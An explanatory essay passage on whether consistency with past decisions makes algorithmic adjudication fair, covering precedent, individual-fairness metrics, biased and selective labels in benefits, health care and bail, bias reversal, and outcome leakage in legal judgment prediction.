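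### When several answers are acceptable

In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) looks for cases in which that principle might make a difference. If good reasons determine the results of two similar cases, the results will be the same without the principle. It can matter only when those reasons don't determine a single result. His main example is an armed robbery for which any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be proportionate. If one court gives a robber 10 years, may the next court give 12 for a robbery that is the same in every relevant respect?

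The second robber can't call 12 years excessive in itself. He might still suspect that the judge disliked him, since no reason explains the extra two years. Marmor agrees that removing such suspicions is valuable, but he thinks published reasons and appeals often do this better than a duty of consistency, because a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases.

Marmor also doubts that predictability is always worth having. Taxpayers should be able to work out their bills in advance, but there is no reason to help robbers predict their sentences. When a court must choose between values that can't be ranked, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, requiring later courts to repeat its choice prevents them from trying the alternative and learning from the results. He does not reach a general answer.

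His robbery example is the strongest case for using a program. A fixed program applies the same weights to everybody, so a judge who follows it can't invent a distinction for one defendant. If it gives 10 years for every such robbery, the second robber has the assurance he wanted and nobody receives a disproportionate sentence. This works only if the past sentences were within the acceptable range, and the record of them can't show whether they were.

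### Courts that are equally likely to be wrong

Courts also follow precedents they think are mistaken. In 2016 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that restricted abortion clinics. In 2020 it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, although by then most of the justices believed the Texas decision was wrong.

A recent defence of following precedent, the tiebreaker argument, starts from the concession that fairness never favours repeating an actual mistake. Having executed one innocent person is no reason to execute another. But if a court decided the first case correctly, it is unfair to decide a like case differently. A court that disagrees with a precedent can't be certain whether the precedent or its own view is mistaken, so it should compare how likely each is to be wrong.

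Let p be the chance that the earlier court was right and q the chance that the present court is right, given that they disagree. Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the additional value of a fair one. Following the precedent has an expected value of p(C + F), because if the earlier court was right, the present court decides both correctly and fairly. Departing from it has an expected value of qC. Following is therefore better when

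p(C + F) > qC, which is the same as F/C > q/p − 1.

If the two courts are equally reliable, p equals q and the right-hand side is zero. Any positive value for fairness then favours following the precedent, and doing so does not reduce expected correctness. Equal reliability is plausible for the Supreme Court over four years, since seven of the eight justices who decided the Texas case also heard the Louisiana one, and the Court deliberated for 17 weeks both times.

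The table shows how valuable fairness must be when the present court is the more reliable of the two.

| Chance the earlier court was right (p) | Chance the present court is right (q) | Following is better if fairness is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | anything at all |
| 4 in 10 | 6 in 10 | more than half as much as correctness |
| 3 in 10 | 7 in 10 | more than 1.3 times as much |
| 1 in 7 | 6 in 7 | more than 5 times as much |

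The last row covers the case where earlier errors fall on one group. Suppose past officials were right in 80% of ordinary cases but only 40% of cases involving people they distrusted, while today's official is right 80% of the time with everyone. When they disagree about an ordinary claim, each is equally likely to be right and the tiebreaker argument applies. For a claimant from the distrusted group, if the officials' errors are independent, there is a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) that today's official is right and the earlier one wrong, and an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4) of the reverse. Today's official is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements about this group, and fairness would have to be worth more than five times as much as correctness to justify following the earlier decision. Once someone has proved that the earlier decision was wrong, p is zero and no value of F is large enough to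 justify following it.

A prejudice is harder to deal with when today's officials share it. If they too are right only 40% of the time about this group, p again equals q and the formula favours following the old decisions. Like an agreement test, the formula only compares the two sets of officials with each other, so it can't show that both are usually wrong.

Following precedent also concentrates mistakes. If officials who are each right 80% of the time decide 1,000 identical claims independently, about 200 people get the wrong answer. If they all copy the first decision, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 people do and an 80% chance that nobody does. The expected number of wrong answers is 200 either way. If the first decision was wrong, one successful appeal could correct every error, but somebody has to bring it.

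### Following precedent and matching outcomes

Even if the tiebreaker argument succeeds, it supports following precedent, not matching a file of past outcomes. Most decisions are not precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that most cases concern a dispute about what happened, and only those that resolve a dispute about the law can bind later courts. Lower courts must follow higher ones, appeal courts usually follow their own earlier decisions, and higher courts need not follow lower ones. But an ordinary training file counts each case once, whoever decided it and whatever the dispute was about.

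A precedent also includes more than its outcome. A typical common-law judgment sets out the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. Lawyers call the binding part the *ratio decidendi*, roughly the ruling read in the light of the reasoning. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her. The reasoning helps lawyers decide whether the case covers only drinks, everything people consume, or any product that could injure someone, whereas the label "claimant won" is consistent with all three.

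The reasons also let a later court distinguish a case, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference. The Encyclopedia's example is a trustee who wrongly gives away trust property. A court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing but has used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it if it makes a narrower ruling consistent with the first result. It can't rely on a fact that was also present in the first case, because that would imply that the first court got it wrong.

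A judge can distinguish a case from earlier ones the first time a new fact appears. A model that learns only from outcomes has no basis for giving weight to a fact that was absent from its training cases. It may separate cases that judges have distinguished many times, but it may also separate them by surname if past officials did so. A judge who did the same would have to defend the distinction in public.

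The contrast between following the law and matching past decisions is sharpest when a higher court overrules a practice. Suppose an office has refused 1,000 claims supported by physiotherapists' letters, and an appeal court holds in a single case that such letters are good evidence. A model that keeps refusing these claims agrees with 1,000 of the 1,001 decisions, or 99.9%, while a model that applies the court's ruling to all of them agrees with only one. For a lawyer, the appeal court's decision settles how the claims should be decided, and courts normally treat such a ruling as stating what the law had been all along. A developer could delete the 1,000 refusals from the training data, but would need to know the law to see why they should be deleted.

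Foran (2022), in *The Cornerstone of Our Law*, writes that in British public law the case for consistency grows stronger as more people receive the same treatment. But he is describing a presumption, which officials can rebut with good reasons. He adds that nobody seriously thinks officials must always follow a past pattern.

This comparison may be too generous to judges. Schauer notes that most empirical studies find that precedent rarely determines what the US Supreme Court decides, however often the justices cite it. He also argues that a system of precedent has judges treat cases as alike despite their differences, rather than simply find likenesses between them. Justice Potter Stewart, for example, dissented in 1965 when the Court protected the use of contraception, but in 1973 he accepted that decision as a reason to protect abortion, although the two differ in obvious ways. A model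 also groups unlike cases, but Stewart wrote an opinion that people could criticise, whereas nobody has to defend a grouping that training produced because it fitted the data.

### Measuring likeness

Computer scientists have their own version of the like-cases principle, which they call individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their definition requires a similarity metric, a rule that gives any two people x and y a distance d(x, y) between 0 (alike for the purpose of this decision) and 1 (completely different). The program M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

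D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: outcomes can't differ by more than the people do.

Three people claim the mobility benefit. Petra and Quentin cannot walk 50 metres, while Rosa can walk much further. Petra has a doctor's letter, and Quentin and Rosa have letters from physiotherapists. A program trained on the office's records gives Petra a 90% chance of a grant and the other two a 10% chance each. The table tests the program with two metrics, each of which treats two people as either alike (distance 0) or completely different (distance 1). Under the first, people are alike if they are on the same side of the 50-metre line. Under the second, they are alike if the same kind of professional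 signed their letters.

| Pair | Difference in chance of a grant | Distance by walking ability | Distance by type of letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra and Quentin | 0.8 | 0 (condition broken) | 1 |
| Quentin and Rosa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petra and Rosa | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The program is unfair under the walking metric and fair under the letter metric. The statute can show which metric is right, but the inequality can't, so the legal and moral judgment lies in choosing d.

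Even a metric that looks sensible can conflict with the statute. If d were the difference in walking distance divided by 100 metres, claimants who can walk 49 and 51 metres would be 0.02 apart, so their chances of being paid could differ by at most two percentage points. But the statute requires the office to pay one and refuse the other, so a program that applied the statute perfectly would fail the test.

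*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says the people who set the policy should choose the metric, and warns that this is not simple. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests education and job experience as possible measures of similarity between job applicants, but an employer would still have to decide how many years of experience make up for a missing degree. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to bring in a human arbiter. That could work well if the arbiter knows the statute. But if the office picks one of the officials who used to refuse physiotherapists' letters, that official may define similarity in a way that brings back the old practice.

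The choice of metric also affects whole groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees two groups equal rates of favourable decisions only if the metric places the groups close together. If it places them far apart, the rates can differ greatly. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that developers who work from a sample of people can't guarantee the condition for every pair in the population.

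A program that refuses everybody is useless, but it also meets the condition under every possible metric, because the difference between any two people's chances is zero, which can never exceed d. The condition limits how differently a program may treat similar people but doesn't require it to treat different people differently, so it doesn't address Aristotle's complaint about giving equal shares to unequals.

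### Less variation

Consistency does have a benefit. Judges and officials differ, so a person's result can depend on who gets the file. If three judges would give Marmor's robber 8, 10 and 12 years, a program that always gives 10 removes that luck, and every defendant still receives a proportionate sentence.

But suppose the same judges are harsher with robbers from one district and give them 12, 14 and 16 years, when any sentence above 12 years is disproportionate. A program that learns the middle of that range gives all of them 14. It removes as much variation as before, but now every sentence is excessive, even for the defendant who would have received 12 years from the most lenient judge.

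The program also makes such errors harder to notice. Peters observes that if there is only one right answer and two people with the same claim get different results, at least one has been treated unjustly. Inconsistent officials produce such pairs by accident, and a refused claimant who hears of a successful one has grounds to complain. If a program refuses both, neither can point to a successful claimant. Collier exposed the weights at St George's by double entry, but most applicants could not run such a test.

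## How do recorded decisions come apart from right answers?

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B claim a benefit, and 500 in each group deserve it. Past officials granted all 500 deserving claims from A but only 400 of the 500 from B, and refused all other claims. A model that copies these decisions agrees with the record in every case.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
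| Claimants who deserve a grant | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Claims the officials granted | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Claims the model grants | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Model's wrong decisions | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Model's right decisions | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The model is right in 95% of cases, but all 100 errors are refusals of people in B who deserved a grant. A deserving claimant from B has a one in five chance of being refused, while a deserving claimant from A has no chance of being refused. A fairness measure that used the recorded decisions as the correct answers would show no errors in either group.

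Something similar seems to happen in American disability insurance. In *Disability Insurance*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) matched survey answers to administrative records and found that the Social Security Administration wrongly rejects many people who are too disabled to work. It was 12.8 percentage points more likely to reject a work-disabled woman than a work-disabled man with similar health conditions, occupation and demographics. Assessors judged the women more able to work. The survey answers are imperfect too, since people may misjudge or misreport their limitations. In an earlier version, Low and Pistaferri (2019) conclude that this noise exaggerates the error rates but doesn't explain away the gap between women and men.

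### How scattered refusals become a rule

A model can copy the 100 wrong refusals exactly only if something in the files distinguishes those claimants, such as a physiotherapist's letter. Officials' mistakes are often more scattered. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse a form of bias in which each deserving member of group B is independently recorded as a refusal with probability v. In the example, v is 0.2.

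Let p be the share of claimants with a given file who deserve a grant. If officials refuse the undeserving and a fraction v of the deserving, the recorded grant rate for that file is (1 − v)p. A model that tries to match the record as often as possible grants a claim when officials granted more than half of the claims with the same file. For group B, this means it grants only when

(1 − v)p > 1/2, which is the same as p > 1/(2(1 − v)).

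For group A, v is zero and the threshold is one half. For group B it rises with v.

| Share of deserving B claimants wrongly refused (v) | Model grants a B claim only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 1 (so never) |

The damage depends on how clearly the files show who deserves a grant. If every file shows this plainly, p is always 1 or 0. Because officials granted 80% of the deserving B files in this case, the model grants all of them and corrects the officials' 100 mistakes. It is always right but agrees with the record in only 95% of cases, whereas the model that copied the refusals always agreed with the record but was right in only 95% of cases.

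Unclear files produce the opposite effect. Suppose 100 claimants from each group have the same ambiguous medical report, and 60 in each group deserve a grant. Officials, who also interview claimants, granted 60 of these claims in A and 48 in B. The model has the report but not the interview. It grants all 100 claims in A, because officials granted more than half of them, and refuses all 100 in B, because officials granted fewer than half. The officials refused 12 deserving people from B, but the model refuses all 60.

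In Blum and Stangl's version, suppose that even the best possible reading of the files misjudges a third of claimants. Then two-thirds of the B claimants with promising files deserve a grant. Once v, the share of deserving B claimants whom officials refuse, passes one quarter, officials have granted fewer than half of the promising B claims, and the model that best matches the record refuses everyone in B.

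More data doesn't help, because the model is estimating the rate of recorded grants, which is 48%, while 60% of the claimants deserve a grant. With 100 ambiguous B files, the number of recorded grants varies by chance around 48. About three times in ten it would exceed 50, and the model would grant these claims by luck. With 10,000 files, the recorded rate would almost never exceed half, so the model would almost always deny them. Blum and Stangl prove their results for unlimited data, so they look for a remedy in how the model is trained.

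Deleting the column that records group membership may not help either, since other details can reveal it, as surnames did at St George's.

### Predicting a stand-in

In the A and B example, officials' decisions stand in for what claimants deserve. Developers make a similar substitution when they train a model on events. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into two steps. In the measurement step, a developer chooses a recorded quantity, Y, to represent the unrecorded thing that matters, Y*. Many developers do this without noticing, when they pick a column to predict. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to output Y. A held-out test can check the prediction step, but it can't check the measurement step because Y* is not in the data.

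Guerdan and colleagues recommend the oracle test, a thought experiment they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts Y perfectly and ask what worries remain. In the A and B example, the model that copies officials already predicts Y perfectly, and 100 people still lose a benefit they deserve.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which the available labels can mislead. The examples in the table are simplified.

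| Problem | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The recorded quantity differs systematically from what matters | Rearrest stands in for reoffending |
| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | A struggling student gets a tutor, passes, and enters the data as low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one of the possible decisions | Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court |
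| Selection bias | Earlier decision-makers favoured some kinds of people, who are therefore over-represented among the known outcomes | Judges rarely released people from one district |
| Confounding | Something missing from the file affected both the decision and the outcome | Judges jailed defendants who seemed agitated, and agitated defendants miss court more often |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise when decisions affect outcomes or determine which outcomes anyone sees.

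The best-known case of measurement error comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and choose the patients with commercial software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using the inputs, scores and later health records for one widely used product. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

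The software did not use race. It predicted a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and by that standard it treated Black and White patients about equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

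The gap arose because Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. If the health system spends less on one group's illnesses, even a perfectly accurate forecast of spending will underestimate that group's needs.

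To test how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
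| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. A developer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice unimportant, because each model also did reasonably well at finding patients who scored highly on the other targets. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

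Doctors' review did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) generalise this point in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. A proxy is biased when its relationship to what it stands in for differs between groups, and checking a model against that proxy can hide the resulting unfairness. Fitting a separate cost model for each race might even make the unfairness worse, since each model would predict its group's spending more accurately.

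The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the file only after a doctor diagnoses it. A benefit office would face the same problem if it treated every refusal as correct unless the claimant won an appeal. People who can't get advice, or are too ill to fight the decision, appeal less often, so the office would count many refusals of their claims as correct only because nobody challenged them.

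### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions avoid part of the measurement problem. Under New York law, judges in bail hearings are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, and courts record missed dates fairly reliably. But the labels are selective because courts learn the outcome only for defendants whom a judge releases.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 80 who seem calm, and 8 of them miss court. The judge jails the other 20, who seem agitated, and 10 of them would have missed court if released. The true risk for this file is 18%, but a developer using only the data on released defendants would estimate 10%. Without knowing anything about the 20 in jail, the developer can say only that the risk is between 8% (if all 20 would have turned up) and 28% (if none would).

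*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach to the general problem, deriving ranges of possible results for certain ways of scoring errors when judges use information missing from the files. To get exact results, it assumes that every kind of file has some chance of either decision, and that released and detained people with the same file carry the same risk, which does not hold for the agitated defendants.

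*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that selective labels, where outcomes are known only for some people, appear wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a model may look accurate on people with known outcomes while doing much worse for groups whose outcomes are mostly missing. Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a bail algorithm discriminates, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) had to develop new methods to measure this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*.

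*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed attempt to deal with selective labels in bail. According to the 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, the data included 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 who were subject to a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the sample, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained a model on age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released defendant would miss court.

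The judges and the model often disagreed. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have known the risk and accepted it. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because the court's work schedule largely determined which judge heard a case.

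They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose outcomes were known. They then used the model to choose which of these people to jail, starting with the riskiest, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. This method only involves jailing people whom a judge released, so it doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved if released.

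| Compared with the most lenient judges | Rise in the share of defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual decisions | 13.0 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Model, matching the judges' fall in missed dates | 6.3 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Model, matching the judges' rise in jailing | 13.0 percentage points | 32.9% |

Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk. If they had differed from more lenient judges only in accepting less risk, they would have started with the riskiest defendants that lenient judges released.

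Replacing all the judges' decisions is harder to evaluate, because the model would also release people whom judges had jailed. For these people the researchers filled in outcomes from released defendants with similar files. In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that following the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. (They call missed dates "crime" in the New York data.)

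One objection is that jailed defendants may have been worse risks than their files suggest, like the agitated defendants in the invented example. The working paper tests an extreme case in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Even then, the model achieves 58.3% of the estimated fall in missed court dates. So the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the benefit doesn't seem to come entirely from how the researchers filled in the missing outcomes.

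### Predicting outcomes and copying judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions, as a developer who had only records of past decisions would have to do. If judges made good use of what they saw in court, the model should have done worse than they did, since it had only the case files, but it did better. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. With the same increase in jailing, the model would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%.

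A model that copies judges' decisions smooths out one-off influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's clothes, much as a majority vote would. Models trained on a single judge's cases also beat the judges, so the benefit didn't depend on pooling many people's opinions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges departed from their usual patterns mostly because of noise rather than useful private information.

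But the copy achieved only about half the gain of the model that predicted missed court dates. The copy repeats judges' consistent mistakes, such as underrating the risk posed by certain defendants, whereas a model trained on outcomes can learn that those defendants often fail to appear. The copy would probably score higher on an agreement test, since it was trained to match judges. A developer who relied on that test would then choose the model that made worse decisions by the law's standard.

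Later work supports the claim that some judges make consistent mistakes, but it doesn't show that all do. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting whether defendants will commit misconduct before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Whom to detain

Even with a perfect forecast, someone has to choose how much risk to accept. A city could use the New York forecasts to cut missed court dates by a quarter, to jail about two-fifths fewer people, or to do some of both.

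Whether to detain a defendant depends on a judgment about harms as well as an estimate of risk. Let r be the chance that the defendant will miss court, M the harm of a missed court date and J the harm of jailing someone until trial. If nothing else matters, detention prevents an expected harm of rM and causes a harm of J, so it is worthwhile when r > J/M. Someone who thinks jailing is a quarter as bad as a missed court date will detain people whose risk is above 25%, while someone who thinks it is half as bad will use a threshold of 50%. They can agree that a defendant has a 30% risk and still disagree about whether to release him.

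Other aims, such as racial equality, also matter. Under the judges' decisions, 88.9% of the people in jail belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. With the same number of releases, the main algorithm would have raised that share to 90.1%. Kleinberg and colleagues found that they could keep the numbers of Black and Hispanic people in jail from exceeding the judges' figures while preserving almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. This required a different rule for using the forecasts, and someone had to decide to include racial equality as an aim.

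The choice of which event a model predicts also matters. A model trained to predict missed court dates would have reduced rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, while one trained to predict those crimes would have reduced these rearrests by 57.3%. But New York judges weren't supposed to consider public safety in bail hearings, so the second model would have been better at a task that wasn't part of their legal role.

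Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law requires judges to make something close to a prediction. They warn against treating sentencing the same way, because a sentence may depend not only on reoffending but also on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. Most adjudication is even further from prediction. A claim for a mobility benefit depends on whether the claimant can walk 50 metres now, and no later event in the office's files will settle that question. If a country grants someone asylum, nobody finds out whether that person would have suffered persecution at home.

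### When bias reverses

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that training on biased records sometimes produces the opposite bias, contrary to the common summary "bias in, bias out". In its main example, police search pedestrians for contraband. Officers see recorded facts, such as age and location, and unrecorded ones, such as nervous behaviour. They search anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is above some threshold, and biased officers use a lower threshold for Black pedestrians.

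Suppose 100 Black pedestrians have the same recorded facts. Twenty act nervously, and 10 of them carry contraband. The other 80 are calm, and 4 of them carry it. Unbiased officers search only the nervous people and find contraband in half of the searches. Very biased officers search all 100 and find it in 14%. A model trained on search results therefore estimates these pedestrians' risk at 50% if the unbiased officers did the searches, and at 14% if the biased officers did. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

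The result depends on what the model predicts and which cases it learns from.

| What the model predicts | Cases it learns from | Rate under unbiased officers | Rate under biased officers | Effect of officers' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has contraband | Searched people only | 50% | 14% | Reverses |
| An officer searches the person | Everyone | 20% | 100% | Carries over |
| An officer searches the person and finds contraband | Everyone | 10% | 14% | Carries over |

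In the last row, the developer treats everyone officers didn't search as carrying nothing. The biased officers find more contraband because they search more people.

Rambachan and Roth prove that the direction of these effects holds in general under their assumptions. For bias to reverse, the outcome must be visible only when officers act, and officers must discriminate by using a different threshold and use relevant information that the model lacks. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the result may not hold.

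One study used more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, made between 2008 and 2013, to illustrate how the effect of biased decisions depends on what a model is trained to predict. It treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as if it were unrecorded, and deleted some searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias. As bias against African Americans grew, fewer of them appeared in the top half of predicted risk when the model was trained to predict whether searches found contraband. More of them appeared there when it was trained to predict whom officers searched, or when people who weren't searched were counted as innocent.

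The effect also occurs when discrimination excludes people. If a prejudiced manager hires Black applicants only if they are outstanding, those employees will perform unusually well, and a model trained on employees' performance will rate Black applicants more highly than it would have if the manager had been fair. The manager's prejudice still harms the people already turned away, and the higher ratings don't show that the model treats the group fairly. Rambachan and Roth take no position on that question and only compare models trained on more and less biased decisions.

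A tribunal can rarely expect bias reversal. If the only label in its files is "granted" or "refused", a model trained on them predicts what officials did, as in the second row of the table. The officials' bias then carries over into the model's predictions, as it does for group B.

### Decisions that become training data

Once an office uses a model, the model's decisions enter the files that developers may use to train the next one. If labels are selective, meaning that outcomes are recorded only after certain decisions, the model also determines which outcomes developers see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining can then produce a model as far from the right one as the available range of models allows.

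We can restate their example in terms of loans. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 are new to a lender and 100 are previous customers, and all 1,000 would repay. The model has a single weight that can be zero or positive. It adds the weight to a previous customer's score and subtracts it from a new applicant's, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero. The best weight is zero, which lets everyone borrow. With any positive weight, the lender accepts only the 100 previous customers. They all repay, so retraining on their results pushes the weight up to its maximum, and the lender never discovers that it is refusing 900 good borrowers.

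The model in this example is deliberately crude. A better one could represent the possibility that everyone repays, but it would still have no repayment data on new applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues also consider how people respond to a model, for example by changing their applications to get approval. If claimants learn that a program refuses physiotherapists' letters, those who can afford a doctor's letter may get one, and the remaining physiotherapists' letters will come disproportionately from claimants who can't.

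The effect is more direct when the labels are decisions. In the earlier example, 100 claimants from each group had the same ambiguous medical report. Officials granted 60 claims in A and 48 in B, and a model trained on those decisions granted all 100 in A and none in B. Suppose the model decides another 200 such claims the next year, and the office adds the model's decisions to the files.

| Files used for training | Recorded grants in A | Recorded grants in B | Gap |
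|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' decisions only | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Equal numbers of officials' and model's decisions | 80% | 24% | 56 points |
| Model's decisions only | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Sixty of every 100 claimants in each group still deserve a grant. The first model agreed with the officials in 60 of the A cases and 52 of the B cases, or 56% overall. A second model, trained and tested only on the first model's decisions, would agree with those decisions in every case, so it would be right no more often than the first.

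## What do models that predict court decisions show?

Courts publish many of their decisions, which has let researchers build and test models of judges on a large scale. In this field, called legal judgment prediction, a model takes a text about a case and outputs the result. In an early and much-cited 2016 study, which Pasquale and Cashwell criticised, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their models agreed with the European Court of Human Rights in 79% of cases on average.

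Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride objected in 2023 that relatively few studies in the field predict future judgments. Most use text from the judgment itself, which a judge wrote after deciding the case. Sorting finished judgments into "violation" and "no violation" is closer to filtering spam than to forecasting. An applicant deciding whether to go to court could not use such a model, because its input would not exist until the case was over.

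### Answers in the text

A judge who has ruled against a claimant may write that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation. A model can learn that these words go with losing, without learning anything about employment law or human rights. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the input contains information about the answer.

Deleting such phrases would still leave traces of the decision. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues explain in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that a trial generally has two stages. The judge or jury first decides whose version of the facts is correct, and the judge then applies the law to those facts. A model that starts from the facts in a judgment therefore already has the result of the first stage. If a dismissed worker says her manager insulted her and the manager denies it, the tribunal's choice of whom to believe may settle the case.

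*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leakage can help a model predict outcomes. It used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes about matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the model being tested received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. A language model had written both from the judgment and had been told to leave the outcome out of the summary. The model being tested had to answer "win", "loss" or "other", which covers results such as an order for more evidence. To check its answers, a human expert read the full judgments for 1,128 claims.

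Watson and colleagues score their models with a measure called F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. The graduate admissions classifier had a precision of 13.1% and a recall of 55.3% for "admit", so its F1 for that answer was only 21%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the possible answers, giving a rare answer as much weight as a common one.

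The best model used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in the texts. Watson and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek to select the phrases that plausibly revealed the result, such as "respondents failed to", which yielded 200. They then removed these phrases at different points, or removed everything else.

| Who or what made the predictions | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
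| Same model, with the 200 phrases deleted from the test texts | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Model with only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| DeepSeek, after five worked examples | about 54 |
| Doctoral students in employment law, given the same summaries | about 51 |

The model with only the 200 phrases did better than the law students. That doesn't show that it understood employment law better than they did, so the full model's higher score doesn't show that either. Most of the models also scored higher on the quarter of test claims where at least one student had noticed that the text revealed the outcome.

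The retrained model lost less than one point, so the other 4,800 phrases contain nearly all the information it needs to reach its usual score. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are still usable if researchers check them for leakage.

That conclusion needs some caution because the list of 200 phrases is rough. When a law professor sorted a sample of 30 phrases into revealing and harmless ones, DeepSeek's sorting matched the professor's for only 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual legal name for a claim about unpaid wages. If wage claims succeed more often than other claims, a lawyer forecasting the outcome would use that fact too. The list probably also misses some revealing phrases, and the retrained model still used facts that a judge had selected after deciding the case.

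A cleaner test would use only documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues report that Medvedeva and others tried this in 2021 with applications to the European Court of Human Rights, and that performance fell. It may have fallen partly because the early documents did not leak the outcome, and partly because they may lack information that the judges later learned.

### Forecasts from pending cases

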